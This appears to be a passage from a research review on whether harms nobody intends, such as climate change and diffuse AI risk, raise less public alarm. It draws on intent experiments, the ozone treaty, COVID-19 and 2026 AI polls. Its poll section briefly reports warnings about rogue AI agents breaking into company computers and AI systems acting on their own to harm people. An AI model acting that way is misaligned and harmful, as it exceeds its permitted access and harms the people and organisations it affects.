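The water study doesn't isolate the effect of intent, because its two versions also differ in whether a person caused the shortage. In one, a man deliberately diverts the river, and in the other, there is a drought. The gap of $2,367 could come from the intent, the human cause or both. To separate them, the researchers would have needed a third version in which the man diverts the river by mistake. Scientific American describes the comparison group as reading about an accidental diversion, but the Association for Psychological Science and Thinking Slowly both describe a drought.

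Subtracting one experiment's result from the other's doesn't isolate the effect of a human cause. Guesses in dollars were 86% higher for the diverted river than for the drought, and intent alone raised ratings of the pay cut's harm to families by 39%. But a sum in dollars and a rating of harm are different measures, and the stories have little in common.

People who read about the drought estimated the cost almost correctly, while those who read about damage with a perpetrator overestimated it. If people respond to real threats the same way, they judge the threat of climate change roughly accurately but exaggerate that of terrorism. Climate change could still receive too little funding, because money spent on one danger is not available for another. Ames and Fiske make this argument, suggesting that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks when the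 same money might do more good against global warming or malnutrition.

Ames and Fiske think the exaggeration comes from a wish to blame. Someone who wants the culprit punished builds a case against him, and a bigger loss strengthens that case. In their data, the desire to blame the culprit statistically accounted for the whole effect of intent. As Thinking Slowly points out, they could test this only in stories where the same person did the harm in both versions, since nobody was responsible for the lack of rain.

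Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, measured the wish to blame more directly, with methods borrowed from research on animals. When participants could choose what to do after reading about a harm, those who had read about an intentional harm were more likely to choose blaming, condemning and punishing over other appealing tasks. A second experiment measured how much effort people put into blaming, how fast they worked and how long they kept going. These measures are closer to behaviour than ratings are. But Ames and Fiske again compared intentional harm with unintentional harm, so the follow-up doesn't show how much of the error in the water study came from the human cause. The participants were also working to punish somebody rather than to prevent the next shortage.

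### Electric shocks and experienced judges

Gray and Wegner, whose picnic story led people to attribute a flood to God, had earlier tested whether intent changes how much a harm hurts the victim. In *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (2008), they gave volunteers electric shocks, adjusting the voltage for each person to make the shocks very uncomfortable. Each volunteer had met a supposed partner who actually worked for the researchers. The partner sat in another room and chose the volunteer's next task. In one group, the partner chose the shock whenever it was an option. In the other, the partner chose a harmless task about musical pitch, but the volunteers knew that the computer had swapped the two options without the partner's knowledge. The partner's choice led to the shock in both groups, but only one group thought the partner meant it.

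The volunteers rated the intended shocks at 3.62 on a seven-point scale of discomfort and the unintended ones at 3.00. The unintended shocks also hurt less as the session went on, as repeated pain usually does, but the intended ones did not. Gilbert thinks people stop noticing gradual change, and this result suggests they may take longer to get used to a slow harm if they think somebody intends it.

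The study included only 43 people, and a difference that large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred if intent had no effect. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of this study or of Ames and Fiske's 2013 studies, but researchers have found similar effects with different materials.

*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020) tested 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training. The judges had worked in criminal law for 19 years on average and should be especially good at separating how much harm was done from how guilty the person is. All participants read short stories in which one person hurt another, deliberately in half the stories and accidentally in the other half. The harm was equally bad in both halves. Participants rated how wrong the action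 was, how much punishment it deserved and how harmful it was.

Judges, attorneys and people without legal training all rated deliberate harms as more harmful than accidental ones. The judges and attorneys rated deliberate harms about the same as the untrained group did, but rated accidental harms as less harmful. Baez and colleagues describe the experts as less biased about accidents. But the victims' injuries were equivalent, so intent affected the experts' ratings of harm more than the untrained group's. The experts may have read "how harmful was the action" as a question about conduct, which would be reasonable for a lawyer. If the untrained participants also read it that way, their ratings measure perceived damage less well than estimates in dollars do.

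Intent affected ratings of punishment most (0.87 on a statistic that runs from 0, for no influence, to 1), followed by wrongness (0.78) and harmfulness (0.51). People can therefore think an accident deserves much less punishment than a deliberate act but is only somewhat less harmful.

*The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* compares good intentions with no stated intentions, which most of this research does not do. Black and White participants rated the harm done by an act of cultural appropriation at 4.49 on average when the person responsible had bad intentions, 2.99 when they learned nothing about the person's intentions, and 2.32 when the intentions were good. A company that says it is building AI to cure diseases may likewise make any harm it does seem somewhat smaller than if it had said nothing about its intentions.

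### Crime, carelessness, growth and nature

Most harms in these experiments have a culprit, even when nobody intends them. Climate change and diffuse AI harm are more like the hundred farmers whose pesticide poisons a village well. Brown, Peterson and colleagues (2005) provide the best evidence on that kind of cause in *The judged seriousness of an environmental loss is a matter of what caused it*. They asked people how serious various environmental losses were, such as the loss of a herd of elk or a large stand of trees, and told them whether each loss was caused by illegal behaviour, carelessness, economic and population growth, or natural events. These causes are close to the four ways the villagers' well could have become poisonous.

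| Cause of the arsenic | Closest cause in the study | How serious people judged the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoner (intent) | Illegal behaviour | Most serious |
| A smelter's owner (carelessness) | Carelessness | Most serious |
| A hundred farmers (accumulation) | Economic and population growth | Only slightly less serious |
| Rock (nature) | Natural events | Much less serious |

Participants judged elk losses from population and economic growth nearly as serious as losses from crime. If people reacted only to intent, they would have judged them about as serious as losses from nature, because nobody intends growth to harm elk. This is strong evidence against the idea that a harm needs an intending agent to seem grave. Participants also took the side effects of economic growth seriously even though they presumably benefited from it.

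Carelessness seemed about as serious as crime, which seems to conflict with the 39% that intent added in the story of the chief executive. The difference may arise because a chief executive who cuts pay on purpose betrays people who trusted him, whereas an elk can't feel betrayed. Illegal behaviour also need not involve a wish to do damage, since a poacher may only want the meat. The study is therefore better evidence about accumulation than about malice.

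Brown and colleagues offer two explanations for why natural losses seemed least serious. People don't feel that anyone has done wrong or is responsible, and they often consider such losses unavoidable and part of the natural order. The second explanation could reflect good sense rather than a quirk of moral psychology. A forest often grows back after a lightning fire, but houses built in its place remain, and a growing town may clear more forest. Some participants may have judged losses from growth more serious because they expected them to last or spread. This would hardly weaken the result's relevance to AI, since a loss of human control over the economy could also last and spread.

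An earlier experiment by Brown, Nannini and colleagues (2002) found that people consider an environmental loss more serious when humans cause it than when nature does. Most participants judged consistently, and changing the mix of losses listed made little difference to their answers. In 2014, Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin also found that the same number of bird deaths from oil seemed worse to people when humans were to blame for the oil than when it came from a natural source.

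People also say they would pay more to fix an environmental problem if humans caused it than if it had a natural cause. Economists call this the outrage effect. Erwin Bulte and colleagues found a significant outrage effect in a field experiment in the Netherlands, reported in *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems on stated WTP values* (2005), where WTP stands for willingness to pay. They found no support for the further hypothesis that moral responsibility makes a difference.

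For climate change, this suggests that people will pay more to address a harm that humans caused. It does not suggest that reminding them of their own part in it will raise the amount further.

The payments in the Dutch study were also only promises. To make such promises more realistic, economists warn people that respondents tend to exaggerate, or tell them that their answers may have real consequences. Bulte and colleagues tried both methods, and people offered less. The outrage effect may persist when the money is real, but people would probably pay less than they promised.

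A human cause can't raise concern among people who don't believe in it. Chapman and Lickel (2016), in *Climate Change and Disasters*, gave 211 people an article about a famine that followed severe droughts, which one version attributed to climate change. When the article did so, people who were highly sceptical about climate change found more justifications for not helping the victims. Participants in the studies by Brown and colleagues had no reason to doubt the stated cause of the loss, but people can reject the stated cause of a real disaster.

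### The chairman who didn't care

People may see environmental side effects as intentional. In Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiment, most people said that a chairman who cared only about profit had intentionally harmed the environment when his programme damaged it. In another version, the chairman is told that the programme will help the environment. He again says that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit, and the environment improves. People generally said that he had not helped it intentionally. They also thought he deserved blame for the harm but little praise for the help.

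The chairman's knowledge and desires are the same in both stories. If people decided first whether he acted intentionally and then whether to blame him, they should have called both effects intentional or neither. Whether an effect is good or bad seems to influence whether people see it as intentional. A replication project led by Klein (2018) repeated the experiment with thousands of people in many countries and found the same asymmetry.

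This undermines Markowitz and Shariff's assumption that a side effect looks blameless because nobody aims at it. People can treat a harm as intentional if somebody knew about it and went ahead. That could apply to oil executives and to the head of an AI company who has publicly warned that the technology could go badly wrong but continues to build it, although such a person would not normally say they don't care about the harm.

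Most contributors to climate change are much less like the chairman. His vice-president tells him plainly what will happen, and his decision alone is enough to cause it. The petrol one driver burns makes no noticeable difference to the climate, and nobody presents the driver with a decision about whether to accept the warming.

The managers in the food example fall between the chairman and the driver. Suppose an adviser tells the head of a distributor that AI will cut costs, but that nobody will be able to control the food supply if every distributor uses it. The head replies that this is a shame, but the company will fail if its rivals switch and it doesn't. Fewer people would probably call the result intentional than in the chairman's case, because the head regrets it, couldn't prevent it alone and has no good alternative. They might still blame the head for not warning the regulator.

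*Cold Side-Effect Effect* tested whether emotion explains Knobe's result and found that it doesn't, so people can apparently judge a side effect intentional without first getting angry. That weakens the link between judging a harm intentional and being alarmed by it, because Gilbert's argument is about what makes people afraid or outraged, and someone could calmly tell a researcher that the chairman harmed the environment on purpose.

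### One culprit or many

Even if people hold someone responsible for a side effect, they may react less strongly when responsibility is spread across many people. For example, if several strangers each take one part of Jill's bicycle, she loses as much as she would to a single thief but has no single person to be angry with.

*Action Tendencies and Characteristics of Environmental Risks* comes closest to testing this for environmental harm. 400 people aged 16 to 77 read about environmental risks that had a human or natural cause, and a single cause or many together. The stories also varied in how far away the harm was and whether it affected the reader, other people or nature. Participants rated how much they favoured each of 31 responses, which the researchers grouped into help, aggression, escape, political action and self-focus. Human causes provoked aggressive responses, especially when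 there was a single human agent.

So spreading a harm over many contributors seems to reduce anger somewhat. But aggression was only one of the five types of response. A government that wants to slow the spread of AI needs voters to support a law, but it may not need them to be hostile to anyone. Less aggression could even help, if people who are less angry at one company are more willing to consider rules for the whole industry.

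Culprits can also be hard to identify. Deborah Small and George Loewenstein reported in 2005 that people punish an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an equivalent one not yet identified, even when the identification tells them nothing meaningful about the person. People also felt angrier at the identified wrongdoer, and this anger explained the harsher punishment. The finding suggests that "this distributor caused the shortage" would make people angrier than "one of the twenty distributors caused the shortage", even if they didn't know the company's name or record.

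Both experiments concern how strongly people want to act against a culprit, and neither shows that people consider the damage smaller when it has many causes. In Brown and colleagues' study, people judged losses from growth nearly as serious as losses from crime, even though the losses from growth had countless contributors and none was identified.

### Where mistakes excuse less

Gilbert traces people's sensitivity to intent to the evolution of the human brain. If he is right, intent should matter to people everywhere, though perhaps more in some places than in others. The anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues studied ten societies and found large differences in how much intent mattered (2016). Barrett and Saxe describe the results in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021). In one story, a man puts insecticide in a local water source, either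 knowing that it is poisonous or believing that it is safe. In places such as Los Angeles, people almost completely excused such reasonable mistakes. In most of the other societies they did not, and in some they judged the mistaken poisoner to be nearly or exactly as bad as the deliberate one.

Many societies also have rules that disregard intent for some harms. Of the 38 societies with enough information in an archive of historical ethnographies, 16 punished or demanded compensation for some harms, usually killings, even when no one had meant them. Of the 71 societies with information on collective guilt, 45 held a whole group responsible for what one member had done.

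Barrett and Saxe argue that cultures can't be sorted into those that care about intent and those that don't. In many parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings failed crops, accidents and the deaths of children, even if the couple didn't know they were related. Innocent people have to help pay for the ritual that repairs the harm. But the same people distinguish sharply between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose. In the study of ten societies, too, the importance of intent depended about as much on the kind of wrong as on the society.

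The Malagasy belief is unusually close to the case of an unintended catastrophe, at least in how people respond to it. The harm threatens everyone, the people who caused it may not have known what they were doing, and the community still treats it as urgent. However, two people can be held responsible in the Malagasy case, and every story about a poisoned well also has someone to blame. None of this research shows how people in these societies would respond if thousands of strangers shared the blame.

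The response to AI is harder to predict from experiments on Americans if people in Los Angeles forgive an honest mistake more readily than most. American studies may then exaggerate how much less alarmed people are by a harm nobody intends.

### How much alarm is lost without intent

The effect of removing intent depends heavily on what researchers measure. It reduces the perceived size of a harm modestly. Without intent, the rated harm of the pay cut was about 28% lower (equivalently, intent raised it by 39%), and the rated pain of the shocks was 17% lower. For harm to elk and trees, changing the cause from crime to economic growth made little difference. If people judged an AI catastrophe the same way, they would consider one that grew out of competition somewhat less bad than an equally deadly attack, but still very bad.

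The loss is larger for anger and the wish to punish, and it probably grows with the number of contributors. These experiments do not estimate the loss for fear or for how people rank a danger against other problems. This gap is serious because fear may well be the part of alarm that matters most before a disaster, when there is not yet anything to punish.

Nearly all the harms in these experiments had already occurred, so participants only had to judge how bad it was that a river was dry or trees were gone. Someone thinking about diffuse AI harm must first judge whether it will happen, and moral judgments could affect that too. In a master's thesis on political threats, Relihan-Johnson (2018) found that the more strongly people condemned a threat, the more likely they thought it was to cause physical harm. If condemnation makes a danger seem more likely, a danger that nobody condemns may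 seem unlikely as well as less bad, and people could neglect it even if they fully accepted how terrible it would be. But the result is a correlation, and people may condemn what they already think is dangerous.

The stories are also very short and state the cause in a sentence, which removes most of what makes diffuse harm hard to notice. A participant who reads that economic growth killed a herd of elk doesn't have to connect a new road in one year with a smaller herd ten years later, or listen to a developer who says the elk were already dying. The experiments show how people respond once they know what happened and why, but people in the middle years of the food example don't know either of those things.

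There is even less evidence on action. Participants chose tasks that let them punish someone, promised money, or said which responses they preferred, but none had to give up cheaper food or vote against their own party.

A better experiment would describe the same future disaster to four groups, such as a month in which no food reaches the shops, but give each group a different possible cause: saboteurs, a careless software company, competition between distributors, or a solar storm. The researchers would ask how likely and how bad the disaster was, how afraid and how angry people felt, and where they ranked it among other problems, then give them a chance to donate real money to prevent it. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that the group reading about competition would consider the disaster nearly as bad as the group reading about sabotage would. Existing experiments don't show whether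 that group would also be nearly as frightened or donate nearly as much.

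## Responses to other threats without a perpetrator

In the experiments on intent, participants read a few sentences that told them who or what had caused a harm. Real dangers come without such an explanation, and people respond to them over months or years. People have responded strongly to some other dangers that nobody intended. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer from chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, and in 2020 billions of people stayed at home because of a virus. These responses were stronger than we would expect if the lack of a perpetrator weakens alarm.

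### Terrorism and natural disasters

Some real cases fit Gilbert's argument. In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) tries to explain why Americans supported major steps against terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but remained fairly indifferent to climate change. He thinks that people weigh costs and benefits intuitively, and that four things influence the result: they think a danger is more likely if they can easily recall an example, they pay too little attention to how improbable a frightening outcome is, they feel outrage, and they care too little about the future.

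Of these four, only outrage depends much on having a perpetrator. Sunstein predicted that Americans would support major steps on climate change under either of two conditions, neither of which requires someone to blame: if the steps seemed cheap enough, or if new information, perhaps from a striking incident, persuaded them that they had a lot to gain fairly soon.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi compared terrorism with natural disasters, which can also kill many people suddenly. In his 2009 study, about 1,100 Americans chose between pairs of policies that cost the same but prevented different numbers of deaths from causes such as terrorist attacks or traffic accidents. Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities* reports that they valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as much as preventing one from a natural disaster.

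This looks like good evidence that intent matters, though people also valued preventing a traffic death about as much as preventing a death from terrorism, and hardly any driver means to kill anyone. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern for lost elk and trees. People gave similar weight to losses caused by crime and by economic growth, and far less to losses from natural causes. Both results suggest that a human cause matters more than intent. However, Americans are much more likely to die on the road than in a terrorist attack, so if they cared only about their own safety, they should have valued preventing traffic deaths much more. Intent may explain why they didn't.

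Viscusi's explanations mostly concern factors other than intent. People may think that those who build on a flood plain took the risk because they expected help afterwards, and people may not identify with disaster victims. People also dread terrorism and feel unable to control it. That dread may come partly from knowing that terrorists mean to kill, but the other explanations would apply even if nobody cared about intent. People who had lived through a hurricane gave disaster deaths over a third more weight than others did. The survey also reminded respondents of the 11 September death toll before asking about terrorism, so their answers may not apply to smaller attacks.

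People can also value preventing two intended harms differently, or care more about an accident than a murder. A later survey described by Newswise found that people gave more weight to preventing deaths from mass shootings than deaths from international terrorism, even if they thought terrorism threatened them more. In a British study of 145 people by Chilton and colleagues (2006), dread raised the value of preventing a death by a factor of 8.7 for rail accidents but by no more than 1.9 for murder, compared with pedestrian accidents. Some participants seem to have used simple rules that led to irrational answers, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

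### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) became popular in refrigerators because the alternatives could catch fire or poison people. Manufacturers later used them as propellants in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from harmful sunlight, and more people would get skin cancer. This harm was an unintended side effect of using CFCs.

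Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) lists the ways in which ozone depletion resembles climate change. In both cases, many countries emit gases that stay in the atmosphere for a very long time. Rich countries did most of the damage, and future generations face the greater risk. Yet governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol on ozone in 1987, and emissions of the chemicals it covers have fallen by more than 95%. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change achieved much less, and the United States never ratified it. Nobody intended either problem, so the lack of a perpetrator can't explain why the Montreal Protocol did so much better.

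#### Spray cans in the 1970s

American shoppers responded first, cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half soon after the warning. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from most spray cans. At that point the threat had none of Gilbert's four features. Nobody intended it, no one had yet observed any damage, and the cancers would take years to appear. It also broke no moral rule, since societies have no moral rules about CFCs or carbon dioxide.

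Sunstein points out that people can easily picture skin cancer and that giving up spray cans is no hardship. A person can switch to a roll-on deodorant without being very frightened. The drop in demand therefore shows that people will act against a threat that has no perpetrator, but is weaker evidence that they felt much alarm.

The public in most European countries was fairly indifferent to the same danger. Sunstein's two points don't explain this difference any better than the lack of a perpetrator does, since Europeans can also picture skin cancer and do without spray cans. Intense media coverage probably helped raise alarm in the United States. European governments also listened to their chemical companies, which warned that tens of thousands of people could lose their jobs, and Britain earned a good deal of foreign currency by exporting CFCs.

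#### From the hole to the treaty

In 1985 a scientific paper reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. This "hole", which grew to the size of the United States, drew wide public interest. According to *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the ozone hole, unlike climate change, became a "hot crisis", which gave people a sense of immediate and concrete risk in their everyday lives. It also came with metaphors that people already understood from popular culture. The danger seemed sudden and near, although the hole was over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives.

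Governments signed the treaty two years later, but public alarm was only one of the reasons. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had told the US Senate in the 1970s that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was speculative. In 1986 it supported international limits, apparently because it had made progress on safe substitutes. American companies had already lost most of their market for CFC sprays, so they stood to lose less from new rules than their European rivals did, and they could hope to sell the replacements.

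The Reagan administration was divided until the president's economic advisers concluded that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the limits would cost, even on the industry's estimate. Both the advisers and the EPA expected more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165 if nobody acted. That is an average of about 28,000 a year over 178 years, and many of the victims had not yet been born. Officials didn't need to feel alarmed to act on this calculation. This counts against the last premise of the argument from climate change, that governments do little about a danger that raises only weak alarm.

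Sunstein concludes that the ozone treaty succeeded mainly because it was a good bargain for the United States, which would have gained from cutting its CFCs even if no other country had done so. The Kyoto Protocol looked like a bad bargain to American politicians of both parties. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion, and how much more countries would have to do about it. Jacquet later conceded much the same when she cited the ozone treaty against Gilbert. All three accounts are compatible with the explanation that people and governments act on an unintended harm when they can prevent it cheaply.

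### COVID-19

Low cost can't explain the strong response to COVID-19, which was extremely expensive. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Within weeks, governments on every inhabited continent had closed schools and businesses and told people to stay at home. People stopped visiting their parents, and many lost their jobs. Sisco and colleagues found that worry about the virus also rose quickly in the United States, Italy and China.

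The virus had two of Gilbert's features. It was abrupt, because cases could double in a few days, and near, because anybody could catch it that week. It had no intent, and it didn't offend people morally at first, although many were soon furious with politicians and neighbours who broke the rules.

Some people did blame the Chinese government for hiding the Covid-19 outbreak, or suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. But an escape would have been careless rather than intentional. People who thought the virus came from an animal also stayed at home, so people didn't need someone to blame in order to be afraid, although blame may have made some of them angrier.

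Staying at home is an imperfect measure of fear, because in many places the law required it. But governments had to think the danger was urgent before they passed such laws, and the police could not have enforced the laws if most people had refused to obey them.

After three months of lockdown, most respondents to a British survey by Evensen and colleagues still considered climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19. So people can think one danger is bigger and still do far more about another. Immediacy may explain the difference, since few people had to fear that climate change would kill a relative within the month.

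People could also protect themselves from the pandemic by acting alone, in a way they can't with climate change. A family that stayed at home was less likely to catch the virus, whatever the neighbours did, whereas a family that gives up its car still has the same climate as everyone else. This could explain some of the difference in behaviour even if people were equally alarmed by both threats, but it can't explain why Americans gave up spray cans, since one household's spray cans made no noticeable difference to the ozone layer.

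### Getting used to slow change

The virus spread in weeks, while the climate changes over decades. If people stop noticing slow changes, they may feel little alarm about climate change whether or not it has a perpetrator.

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly people stop remarking on unusual weather. The researchers analysed 2.18 billion posts that Twitter users in the mainland United States wrote between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted the posts about weather in each county each week. They compared these counts with that week's temperature and with temperatures at the same time of year over the previous 15 years. Because some counties had warmed much more than others, and some had cooled, they could see whether people who had recently had a lot of unusual weather commented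 on it less.

An unusually cold week in a cold season led to more posts about the weather, but this effect disappeared once people had seen about five such years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather by what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. Unusual heat stopped being remarkable even faster, though that estimate was less precise.

However, the weather apparently still bothered people after they had stopped finding it worth mentioning. The researchers also measured the mood of posts on other subjects, and these were still gloomier than usual in such weeks after five to ten years.

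A moving standard can hide a lot of warming. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year, and its residents compare each year with the average of the period from two to eight years earlier. That period is centered five years back, so each year seems 5 × 0.05 = 0.25°C warmer than normal. After 50 years the town is 2.5°C warmer than at the start, but the latest year still seems only 0.25°C warmer than normal. With such a standard, what people notice depends on how fast the town is warming, not on how much it has already warmed. Moore and colleagues applied their own, more detailed standard to 40 simulations of a future with high emissions. By that standard, temperatures were only slightly above normal for the rest of the century, and 26% of years seemed cooler than normal.

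Posts about weather measure what people find worth mentioning, which is not the same as alarm. The study also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think people may get used to storms, floods and wildfires less easily. The study doesn't rule out a role for intent either. In Gray and Wegner's experiment, volunteers got used to electric shocks they thought were unintended, but not to intended ones. People might be slower to get used to warming if they believed an enemy was causing it.

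AI may change people's lives fast enough for them to notice. If the share of a company's decisions that no human checks rose by ten percentage points a year, it would be 50 points higher after five years. But the five-year period comes from a study of weather, and people may get used to new software in months.

#### The same trend as a yes-or-no question

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a slow change seems more serious when it looks sudden. SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* describes the design. In the first experiment, nearly 800 Americans read about a fictional town with cold winters, where people liked to skate on the lake. One group then saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. Both graphs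 reflected the same warming trend.

People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, and people who saw the temperatures rated it at 6.6. The difference was modest, at 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. A second experiment with 235 people used records from five real lakes and found a similar gap, 7.8 against 6.7.

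In a third experiment, 392 people said whether they could see a point at which the pattern changed. Of those shown the lake data, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those shown the temperatures. In both groups, people who saw such a point rated the impact higher. Liu and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no data create an "illusion" of a sudden shift.

Neither graph has a perpetrator, so something other than intent made the difference. Abruptness may not be the whole explanation, because a lake that no longer freezes also means no more skating, which people may care about more than a warmer average. The third experiment partly answers this objection, but people who already thought the impact was large might have looked harder for a turning point. The participants rated impact, so the experiments don't show that anyone felt more afraid or would do more.

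The ozone hole may have affected people in a similar way. Antarctic ozone declined over years, but the word "hole" suggests a sudden loss.

### What the cases can show

| Threat | Does anyone intend it? | Abruptness | Nearness | Cost of remedy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism in the United States after 2001 | Yes | High | Felt near, though few people were ever at much risk | High | Strong |
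| Natural disasters | No | Usually high | High in exposed places | Varies | Weaker: Americans valued preventing a death about half as much |
| Ozone depletion, 1974–1978 | No | Low | Low | Low for shoppers | Strong in the United States, weak in most of Europe |
| Ozone depletion, 1985–1987 | No | Seemed high | Seemed fairly high | Moderate, and falling | Treaty a little over two years after the hole was reported |
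| COVID-19 in early 2020 | No | High | High | Very high | Strong within weeks |
| Climate change | No | Low | Some harm now, more later | High | Wide concern, but slow action |

COVID-19 alone refutes the claim that people respond strongly only to dangers that somebody intends. Gilbert's argument needs a more careful premise, that people rarely feel strong alarm at a slow and distant danger unless somebody intends it. COVID-19 barely tests that premise, because the virus was neither slow nor distant. The best test in the table is ozone depletion in the 1970s, which Americans acted on, but at little expense and perhaps without much alarm.

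The table can't show how much difference a perpetrator makes, because terrorism, the only intentional threat in it, is also abrupt. It includes no harm that somebody inflicts on purpose but as slowly as climate change unfolds, such as a hostile state poisoning another country's rivers over forty years. If people responded strongly to that, intent would matter a great deal, but if they got used to it, gradualness would be the better explanation.

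With so few cases, several rules fit about equally well. Perhaps people respond strongly when a danger is abrupt and near, or when the remedy is cheap. Or perhaps they respond when they fear bodily harm, since terrorism, skin cancer and COVID-19 can all kill them. Neither rule explains why most Europeans cared so little about ozone. If a cheap law made companies keep a record of every decision they left to AI, people would support it under the first rule but wouldn't care under the second, because a missing record wouldn't make them fear bodily harm.

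The selection of cases is also biased, because people who write about public responses to danger tend to choose famous successes and failures, such as ozone depletion and climate change. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case turned out, and may be tempted to call a danger abrupt because people responded to it. Ozone depletion, for example, can look slow or sudden depending on whether one starts from the measurements of 1957 or the news of 1985. A fairer test would draw dangers at random from a long list and have one group rate their features and another rate the response.

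In the food example, the danger in the middle years most resembles climate change. Nobody intends it, it grows slowly, the harm is years away, and the remedy raises food prices by a tenth. The table gives little reason to expect a strong response to such a danger, but it can't show that the response would be stronger if there were a perpetrator.

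## Public response to AI risks

Americans' answers to poll questions about AI have turned sharply negative since 2021. This shift doesn't show whether people are alarmed by harm that nobody intends, because people can say they are concerned without being alarmed, and their concern may be about harms that do have a perpetrator.

### What the polls found in 2026

Roser (2026) compared five surveys of random samples in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and all five found more people negative about AI than positive. He left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

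Other polls asked about the speed of AI development and AI's dangers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on AP-NORC's late-September survey of 2,140 adults. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) two days after that survey ended, and ABC News published *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) in October.

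| Poll | Asked in | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Roser | June | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | More concerned 52%, more excited 9%, middle answer 37% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | More harm 53%, more good 34% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September | How fast is AI developing in the United States? | Too fast 64%, too slowly 8% |
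| ABC News | October | Is AI good or bad for society? | Bad 57%, good 42% |

In Pew's surveys, which cover the longest period, people concerned about AI outnumbered those excited about it by about two to one in November 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026. The 2021 question included a short definition of AI and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs", but this wording is unlikely to explain so large a change.

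The share of people who choose the strongest answer is a better sign of alarm than these totals. Although 57% called AI bad for society in October, only 17% called it extremely bad. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38% were "very concerned" that future AI could threaten human survival and 35% were "somewhat concerned". The question was whether AI "could potentially" do this, so people could say yes even if they thought the chance was tiny. Still, 38% is similar to the share of Americans who are strongly worried about climate change.

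Democrats and Republicans differ most on how serious the risks of AI are. In June, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in the West. The lack of a perpetrator can't explain this difference between countries, just as it couldn't explain why Bristol planned deeper emissions cuts than Miami.

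### After the warnings about rogue agents

If people respond mainly to agents, news of AI systems acting on their own should have alarmed them. By late September 2026, warnings about rogue AI agents were prominent enough that Quinnipiac opened its press release with them.

In March, 55% of the 1,397 people Quinnipiac polled expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September the figure was 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. The large increase had come earlier, with the figure rising 11 points between April 2025 and March, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). So the warnings don't seem to have made more people expect AI to harm them in their daily lives.

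The incidents might have raised other fears. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers may frighten people without changing what they expect from the chatbot on their phone. YouGov, which polled people in the same month, described concerns about AI as rising quickly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, although most wanted slower development rather than a stop. These polls don't establish that the incidents caused the worry. Telling whether the share concerned about human survival, 73%, had changed would require an earlier poll that asked the same question.

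Several of the other figures are too old to help. Pew published its results in September but had surveyed people in June.

### Concern and priority

In autumn 2026, Americans were worried about AI but gave other problems priority. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. The economy ranked first in polling by Pew (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*) and Gallup (Saad).

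On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). If each voter named one issue, about 3 in 10 named something else, such as healthcare, immigration or AI.

AI ranked low in Europe too. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers behind the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked unemployment, mental health, war and climate change as more important problems than AI. War has obvious perpetrators but climate change doesn't, and both ranked above AI, so it is hard to attribute AI's low rank to its lack of a perpetrator.

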